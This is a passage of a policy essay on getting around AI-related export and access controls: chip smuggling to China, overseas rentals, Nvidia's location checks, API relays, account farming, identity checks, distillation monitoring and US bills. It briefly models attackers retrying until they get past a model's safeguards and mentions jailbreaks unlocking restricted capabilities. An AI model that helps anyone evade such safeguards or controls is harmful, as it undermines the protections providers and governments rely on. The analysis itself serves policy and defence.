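The 879,868 chips that BIS approved could have replaced the whole smuggling trade if they had all been delivered. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the approved chips represent at least 880,000 H100e, a third more than Epoch AI's median estimate of everything smuggled by the end of 2025. However, EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records, which run from December 2025 to May 2026, carry the label "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in its third quarter would amount to about 89,000 chips at the reported price of $27,000,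 or a tenth of what BIS had approved.

If licensed sales resume, they should hurt some smugglers. The brokers in Epoch AI's cases got about $50,000 per chip, mostly for H100s, and hardly anyone would pay that for an unsupported chip if they could legally buy a slightly better one for $27,000. Smugglers could switch to carrying only chips that BIS will not license. A B200 has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, so smugglers who switched entirely from H100s to B200s and moved half as many chips would still bring China about 25 percent more computing power.

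The licences also go to particular buyers. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, so a military connection does not necessarily rule out a licence. But a university laboratory that wants a few dozen chips is much less likely to go through the licensing process and may still turn to a dealer.

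Licensing can provide cover for smugglers, because an intermediary with a genuine licence could explain why it was ordering thousands of chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that some of Nvidia's requests involved "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as intermediaries. The press release does not give the committee's evidence, and appearing in an application does not prove wrongdoing.

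### Chinese chips

Chinese chips compete most directly with older smuggled hardware, but in 2026 they seem to have been neither good enough nor plentiful enough to meet that demand. Tom's Hardware reports that by June buyers were repurposing gaming cards and bidding up the price of old A100 servers. Companies would have little reason to do either if they could easily get a good Chinese alternative. Martindale (2026), in *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating Supermicro smuggling scandal*, likewise found in July that Nvidia hardware was still worth smuggling despite China's push to develop its own chips.

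Beijing's import limits give Chinese chipmakers a protected market, which may eventually produce better substitutes for Nvidia's chips. But until then, the limits also keep out the legal Nvidia chips that would compete with smuggled ones.

### Renting chips abroad

Renting is a closer substitute for smuggling, because until November 2026 Chinese companies could legally rent the advanced chips they were barred from buying. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives estimates of how much they rent that range from 670,000 to 9 million H100e, but the low and high figures measure different things.

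For the upper end, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100e of American-designed chips sold from 2022 to 2025. She removes chips sold to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, which leaves 16 million. Subtracting the chips that the leading American AI labs use leaves 11 million, and further adjustments bring the total to 9 million. This is the entire worldwide supply available for commercial rental, so Chinese companies could use all of it only if no one else rented any.

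The lower end is the sum of the rentals that journalists have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably near this end if the reports are accurate, and mentions a ChinaTalk simulation with a result of about 1 million. The useful range is therefore closer to 670,000 to 1 million, although the reports could have missed private contracts. Cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and King does not believe they tell the US government.

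Even the low figure is about the same as Epoch AI's 660,000 H100e for smuggling. Renting had therefore become at least as important as smuggling, with far less legal risk, and it must have met some demand that smugglers would otherwise have met. Renting would not suit everyone, because a company working for the Chinese military might not want its data in Malaysia, and a tenant can lose access overnight if the rules change.

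The rental business also made diversion easier to hide. A data-centre company in Southeast Asia had a lawful reason to order tens of thousands of chips for Chinese customers, so a large order was not suspicious in itself, and investigators had to find out whether the chips had stayed in the building. The November rule makes these orders harder to justify, but it also sends some former tenants back to the market for physical chips. The net effect will depend partly on how many of those tenants can make do with the smaller rentals the rule still allows.

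### Prices and routes after the Supermicro arrests

The arrests in March 2026 removed people who had allegedly moved more chips than anyone else in the public record. Prices kept climbing afterwards, whereas they should have risen briefly and then fallen back if the trade had simply shifted to other smugglers. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, says the price of a B300 server had more than doubled from 4 million yuan in the six months to June. The price was $2 million by September, $2.8 million on 9 November according to Downing, and over $3 million later that month.

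This is fairly good evidence that displacement was incomplete, at least for the newest chips. But the arrests cannot explain the whole increase, because the steepest part came six months later. Chinese customs had frozen legal imports by June, Taiwan indicted nine people in August, and by early November Nvidia was pressing its overseas partners to limit Chinese rentals. Demand was growing too. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) describes buyers such as Alibaba and Tencent as willing to pay almost any price for AI servers.

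The November rule on overseas data centres explains even less of the increase. About $800,000 of the increase came before 9 November, ten days before the rule took effect, although some buyers may have anticipated the rule.

There is little direct evidence about routes. The American cases made public in 2026 concern shipments from 2025 or earlier, so they cannot show what smugglers did after March. Malaysian customs officers stopped servers in June, which suggests that the Malaysian route was still in use three months after the arrests, though officials did not name the final destination. In its November rule, BIS singled out five countries where it expects diversion, but this does not show where diversion has moved.

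Second-hand equipment may be a new source of smuggled chips. The thousands of B300s that Stan found for sale in Asia had already left the manufacturer, so a smuggler who bought them would avoid the checks that Nvidia and server makers carry out before a sale. There is no evidence yet that any of these chips have gone to China, though a seller who wanted the highest price would be tempted to sell them there.

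Brokers in Shenzhen still seem to be in business. Ferreira says that finding a restricted chip there is a matter of asking the right person, and one vendor told the Washington Post that he also sold to Russians and Iranians. Nobody has published a count of vendors for 2026 to compare with the 70 to 100 that reporters found in 2024. At November's prices, vendors who still have stock earn as much gross margin from selling one B300 server as they did from selling 38 in late 2025.

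### The dispute over Nvidia's checks

The scandals have increased pressure on Nvidia to vet its customers more carefully. Chen reported in July that Nvidia was further tightening its checks on AI servers, but Dent reported in October that American officials had found gaps in the company's due diligence. FDD had already called the Supermicro affair a clear failure of industry self-policing.

Nvidia defended its checks in May, telling Gerut that its due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers and that diversion was "a recipe for failure" because Nvidia does not service or support diverted systems. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was more cautious before Congress in December. According to International Business Times, he accepted that some chips might be reaching China illegally and said the supply chain was very complicated, since Nvidia sells to computer makers whose products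 then go to data centres and cloud companies.

That is a reasonable defence in the Supermicro case, but a weaker one where Nvidia dealt directly with the customer. Reuters found that Megaspeed had contracts with Nvidia worth more than $13 billion. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, at least five months after Commerce investigators opened their inquiry and a month after they asked for its sales records. The lack of support does not seem to deter buyers much either, given what they were paying for B300 servers in November.

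## Setting access rules that account for circumvention

A company or government that sets an access rule can use the entry condition to predict how people will get around the rule. The rule-setter needs to know who the rule is meant to keep out, how much those people would pay for access, how much it would cost someone to supply them, and what harm the evasion itself would add.

A programmer in Shanghai who uses Claude through a relay is probably not the person Anthropic was worried about, but she helps sustain a market that distillers also use. A block that mostly creates relay customers like her could do more harm than good.

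| Buyer | What they need | What they would pay | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student or programmer in a blocked region | ordinary answers every day | often less than the list price, because Chinese models are a cheap alternative | price and inconvenience |
| Company distilling a model | thousands to millions of answers | more than the list price | the provider noticing |
| Company training a large model | tens of thousands of chips for months | several times the American price | how many chips smugglers can deliver |
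| Someone planning a serious attack | perhaps a few dozen good answers | far more than the answers cost | the model's safeguards |

Raising the price of access would therefore drive away students long before it deterred a distiller. If each answer is 4,000 tokens long (an invented figure), the 5,000 answers that the Shanghai researchers selected in 2024 would cost $800 at the current price of Claude Fable 5.2. At the same length and price, the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax would cost about $2.1 million, which an AI company can afford. A provider has a reasonable chance of noticing 13 million exchanges but almost no chance of noticing 5,000.

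### Why the amount of access matters

A control that fails to stop a determined buyer can still achieve most of its purpose by limiting how much the buyer gets. Suppose a Chinese company wants 100,000 banned chips for a three-month training run, but smugglers can deliver only 10,000 (both figures are invented). If the company has no other chips, the same run would take 30 months, and the model would be badly out of date when it was finished. The company would probably train a smaller model instead.

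Misuse that needs only a few answers works the other way round. Suppose a control blocks nine attempts in ten, and an attacker makes 20 independent attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

Real attempts are not independent, because a provider that spots a pattern can block all of them and an attacker can learn from each failure. Even so, a control that would severely disrupt a large training run might barely slow an attacker who needs only one answer. The attacker keeps that answer even if the provider later closes the account, whereas smuggled chips have to run for months, which gives investigators time to find them.

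Region blocks and identity checks are therefore a weak defence against this kind of misuse. The model's own safeguards matter more, because they still apply when a relay forwards a genuine request.

### Cutting the subsidies that resellers collect

Free credit and generous flat-rate plans give relays cheap access, and providers can change both without checking anyone's identity. However, these offers exist to attract honest customers. A provider could keep some of that benefit by releasing credit in instalments, so that an account farmer whose account is closed in the first week gets only the first instalment. New customers would then have to wait before they could try anything large.

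The following example uses invented numbers to compare ending free credit with requiring a stricter identity check. A provider gives each new account $100 in credit. A reseller opens 10,000 accounts a month for $1 each and sells the credit at 20 percent of the list price, or $20 per account. It opens another 100 accounts with $200 subscriptions and sells the tokens from each for $800.

The provider could require every new account to pass a strict identity check. The reseller can pass it by buying an identity for $10, but 5 percent of the 100,000 honest people who sign up each month cannot or will not show a document. The provider could instead end free credit, but then 15 percent of honest newcomers would not sign up.

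| | No change | Strict identity check | No free credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin on each free account | $19 | $9 | nothing to sell |
| Margin on each subscription | $599 | $589 | $599 |
| Reseller's monthly margin | $249,900 | $148,900 | $59,900 |
| Identities bought each month | 0 | 10,100 | 0 |
| Honest newcomers who show a document | 0 | 95,000 | 0 |
| Honest newcomers lost | 0 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

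Ending free credit cuts the reseller's margin by 76 percent, and the identity check cuts it by 40 percent. But ending the credit drives away three times as many honest newcomers as the check does. If 4 percent of newcomers normally become paying customers, as one AI company told Stripe, the provider loses about 600 future customers a month by ending the credit and 200 by checking identities. The figure of 600 is probably too high, because people who leave when there is no free trial were less likely than other newcomers to pay.

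The reseller also pays identity dealers $101,000 a month because of the check, since farming remains profitable after it has bought the identities. Each account now costs $11 to open, so at this resale price farming is profitable only if the credit is worth more than $55 ($11 ÷ 0.2). If the provider also cut the credit to $50 when it introduced the check, the reseller would lose $1 on each free account and would need only 100 identities a month, for its subscriptions. A check that resellers can pass profitably is bad for the people whose identities are for sale, so a provider should work out what an account is worth to a reseller before introducing a check.

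The example keeps the resale price fixed. If the loss of free accounts raised it to 25 percent of the list price, the reseller's subscriptions would bring in $79,900 a month instead of $59,900, which is still much less than before.

Neither measure does much about subscriptions. Halving each plan's usage limit would cut the reseller's margin on a subscription from $599 to $199. Willison, a moderately heavy user, used only about 40 percent of what his plans allowed, so some honest users would hardly notice the change, but others would reach the new limit in a busy week.

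### Lawful access in blocked regions

A provider could also sell directly to low-risk customers in places it now blocks, most obviously university researchers. They use relatively little, and they need to know which model they are using, which a relay cannot guarantee. A lawful service could attract them by being more reliable, even if it cost more. The provider would have a named institution to contact if something went wrong, and relays would lose some of the ordinary traffic that hides distillation.

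Many other relay customers would keep using relays, because they pay perhaps a tenth of the list price and a lawful service would charge the full price. Some approved users would probably resell their access, so the provider would need a volume cap. The universities most interested in advanced models may also be the ones with military ties. A contract would not remove Anthropic's worry that Chinese law can compel an institution to share data. The Chinese government would also have to agree, since AI services need to register in China.

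A small trial with capped academic accounts seems worth the risk for models without unusual capabilities. The trial would succeed if fewer papers relied on relays, even if total relay sales did not fall.

### Checking identity by capability, and watching use

Identity checks cause less harm if providers reserve them for capabilities that justify the intrusion. Anthropic already does something like this by selling Fable to anyone and Mythos only to vetted organisations. Most people can then use a strong model without showing a passport, which reduces demand for borrowed identities. Checks on organisations are also harder to defeat than face checks, because a laboratory has staff, publications and a history that others can confirm.

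Graded access makes each verified account more valuable, so criminals will put more effort into stealing one. It also requires the provider to know which capabilities are dangerous before it releases the model. And a jailbreak could give an unverified customer some of the capabilities reserved for verified ones.

Monitoring account activity avoids some of these problems, because a relay can hide who wrote a prompt but has to pass on the prompt to get a genuine answer. An account that is active around the clock and switches between dozens of unrelated projects is suspicious whoever registered it. But when few accounts are breaking the rules, many of those flagged may belong to honest customers. If 1,000 of a provider's million accounts were distilling its model, a detector that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest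 customers. Only about 8 percent of the flagged accounts would be distillers.

A provider with those results should not ban every account it flags. It could instead slow the account down, ask for more information or have a person review it. Monitoring also requires storing and analysing customers' conversations, which intrudes on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. It works better against large-scale distillation than against a harmful project split into a few innocent-looking questions.

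### Duties on cloud companies, and payments

Relatively few companies rent out large numbers of chips, so governments can regulate them more easily than thousands of relays. Nvidia has begun to do some of this oversight itself. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a report in The Information that Nvidia now wants neoclouds (companies that buy AI chips to rent them out) to say who their customers are and how much capacity each needs before it allocates any chips.

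A customer list can miss a Chinese company that rents through a shell company, just as smugglers buy chips through one. Companies may also split their rentals to stay below a threshold. The November rule on remote access covers data centres that provide Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Unless regulators add up a tenant's rentals across sites, a company could rent 700 at each of ten data centres and have 7,000 in total. Training one large model across ten sites is slower and harder than training it on a single cluster, so the threshold would still have some effect.

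Honest buyers bear part of the burden. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, said that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He supported extra safeguards but worried about "vilifying an entire region".

A lighter approach is to encourage reporting. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Because reporting would be voluntary, the bill would mainly help companies that want to report a customer but fear legal trouble, and would do little about those that prefer to keep the customer's money.

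The same goes for resellers of model access. OpenRouter could meet a duty to check its customers and share warnings with providers, and it would lose business if it refused. A relay, which already breaks the provider's terms, would ignore that duty.

Payments offer fewer opportunities for enforcement, because American pressure can reach only the cards that relays use to pay providers. A provider could refuse types of virtual card that are often used on banned accounts. That would make accounts more expensive, but it would also exclude honest people who use virtual cards to guard against fraud or have no other way to pay abroad.

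### Chip location checks

A chip cannot reliably report its own position, but a trusted server can calculate the chip's maximum distance by sending it a message and timing the reply. This is the "ping" version of a location check. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within two milliseconds, it can be at most 200 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back.

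Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says this method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart, but it is enough to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from China, which is more than 1,000 miles away. The limit matters more for a data centre in northern Vietnam, near the Chinese border.

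On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks the location and identity of chips. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, while Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses.

Location checks would have helped in the Supermicro case, because a dummy server cannot produce the signed reply that a working chip does. But Nvidia supports these signed replies only on its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips. Epoch AI assumed that most chips smuggled in 2024 were older H100s and H200s, which the checks would miss.

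Voltgrid News also reports that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is permitted. A location check also cannot show who is using the chip, so it doesn't address remote rental. A smuggled chip may never reply to the check, but an honest data centre might also keep its chips offline for security. A missing reply is therefore a reason to inspect, not proof of smuggling. The check is more effective if the buyer cannot order more chips until someone has accounted for the chips that don't reply.

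In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account easier to believe, though a tool that covers 100,000 chips may not work as well on millions.

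### Informants and investigators

A smuggling scheme needs a buyer, freight handlers, warehouse workers and people to forge the paperwork, and any of them could report it. If each of ten participants had an independent 5 percent chance of reporting the scheme, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them did (1 − 0.95¹⁰). For the broker in Epoch AI's table who grossed $53 million, the loss needed to deter him would fall from $212 million to about $133 million if his chance of getting caught rose from 25 to 40 percent.

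Grunewald and Fist recommend informant rewards modelled on those of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalty and has paid them over $2.2 billion since 2011. They infer from these figures that tips helped to collect between $7 billion and $22 billion, although the SEC might have uncovered some of those offences anyway. They also suggest letting private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty.

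Paying informants 30 percent of the fine works less well when the offender is a shell company, because they get nothing if the government can't collect. The government could offer fixed payments for tips that lead to a seizure. It would also have to protect informants abroad and sort useful tips from false ones, which takes staff.

Model providers could try something similar. Some members of Storm-2139 told Microsoft's lawyers that other members were to blame, without any reward. A tip that exposed a large pool of accounts could be worth paying for.

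BIS would need more investigators to follow up such tips. Its 2025 budget was $191 million, according to Grunewald and Fist, and the administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. The $259 million difference is about what smugglers would gross on 98 B300 servers at November's prices. Grunewald and Fist expect extra enforcement to pay for itself through fines. That is doubtful for chip smuggling, since most of the money BIS has recently collected came from established companies with American assets. A better reason to fund investigators is that they can prevent harm even when they collect nothing. But if Commerce officials are blocking investigations, as CBS's sources allege, a larger budget alone will not fix that.

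### The American bills in December 2026

Three chip bills are close to a vote as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include them. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), described the agreement as his first signal of support for the measures. The final text had not been released by 4 December, so the details could still change.

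| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | a House committee passed a version in March; due to join the defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and address remote access | due to join the defence bill |
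| MATCH Act | restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment | due to join the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | bring remote use of controlled chips under export law | passed the House in January; no Senate vote appears to be public |
| Rewards for reporting export violations | pay informants | introduced in the Senate in April 2025; not among the three bills, and neither chamber appears to have passed it |

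The Chip Security Act would leave Commerce a lot of discretion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the House committee's text, which gives the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". Periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify, so Commerce could choose them over ping-based checks. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that periodic visits give a buyer time to move things and argues that inspections should be random. The Supermicro case supports her objection, since the defendants allegedly had time to prepare their dummies.

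Congress seems likely to deal with remote access through the AI Overwatch Act even if the separate bill does not pass. The November rule already covers large rentals, but BIS issued it as an interim rule, and an administration can withdraw a rule much more easily than it can undo a law. Nvidia has asked Congress to put the remote-access rules into law, according to Martin.

The ban on Blackwell sales would not change much immediately, because BIS already does not license those chips for China. For 18 months, it would mainly prevent the administration from reversing that policy the way it reversed its policies on the H20 and H200.

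### What to measure

Regular measurements would make it easier to tell whether a rule is working. The black-market price of genuine access is the most useful one to start with, although it also rises with demand. For chips, somebody could record the price of the same server every month.

A provider that measures how long a relay takes to replace a banned account should also track what the replacement costs. A relay with spare accounts can switch instantly, so the replacement time would stay close to zero until the spares ran out. If the price of a new account tripled while the replacement time stayed at a few minutes, the bans would be having an effect that the provider couldn't see from the time alone.

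The rate of model substitution is harder to interpret because it can rise when a control succeeds. If genuine access becomes scarce, more relays will send customers to a cheaper model. That may help a provider worried about distillation while hurting a researcher who needs reliable results. The rate could also rise with no change in enforcement if relay operators wanted more profit. It should be measured by requests rather than relays, because several small relays that substitute models may matter less than one large relay that does not.

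Providers should also estimate how much harmful use reaches them through relays. Reporting this only as a share could make a successful control look like a failure. Suppose a provider detects 1,000 harmful requests a month, 100 of them through relays. It then cuts the direct requests from 900 to 300, while the relay requests stay at 100. The relay share rises from 10 to 25 percent, although the total number of harmful requests detected has fallen by 60 percent. The provider would have to publish both the share and the total, and would still miss any harmful requests it failed to recognise.

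Governments could contribute data that companies do not have. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) describes a bill introduced in August, the China AI Power Report Act, that would require annual reports for three years on China's AI capabilities, including attempts to evade export controls. Outside researchers could use the unclassified part of these reports to check estimates such as Epoch AI's. But a rise in recorded attempts might only mean that investigators were looking harder.

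### How tight the controls should be

Supporters of tighter controls argue that the leaks should be closed. At a Senate hearing with Nvidia's Jensen Huang on 3 December, Scott said of sales to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Democrats largely agree. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China can exploit.

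The high price of smuggled servers in 2026 supports tightening chip controls, although it also rewards the smugglers who remain. The case for tightening controls on model access is weaker, because relays have stayed cheap and each new check creates more business for people who sell identities.

Others want fewer restrictions. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wants the defence bill passed without measures that he thinks would harm the American chip industry. Beijing objected to the same measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). More legal sales would bring American companies revenue that smugglers now take, should reduce demand for smuggled chips of the same kind, and could keep Chinese developers using American software. But these benefits depend on China allowing the imports,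 and it limited imports of both the H20 and the H200. Legally sold chips also add to China's computing power just as smuggled ones do, so this approach makes sense only if one believes that the extra power is not very dangerous or that China will soon build its own.

A third view is that controls can be worth having even if some people get around them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. China's legal, domestic and smuggled chips came to about 1.9 million H100 equivalents, or 8 to 9 percent of the roughly 22 million worldwide that Epoch's estimate implies. Adding the lower estimates of what Chinese companies rent abroad brings the share to between 11 and 13 percent. If China would have had much more computing power without the controls, they have limited it despite the smuggling. Nobody knows how much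 more, because Beijing's own import limits and the worldwide chip shortage also held China back.

On this view, a control is worth keeping if

(1 − L) × B > H + E

B is the benefit the control would have if nobody evaded it, L is the share of that benefit lost to leaks, H is the burden on honest users and companies, and E is the harm that the circumvention market adds. For chips, L roughly matches the share of computing power that gets through, so a control that leaks a third may keep about two-thirds of its benefit. For misuse that needs only a few answers, L can be close to 1 even when nearly every request fails. Region blocks on ordinary models are the hardest to judge, because they add to E by sending students and programmers to relays, and nobody has measured how much distillation they prevent.
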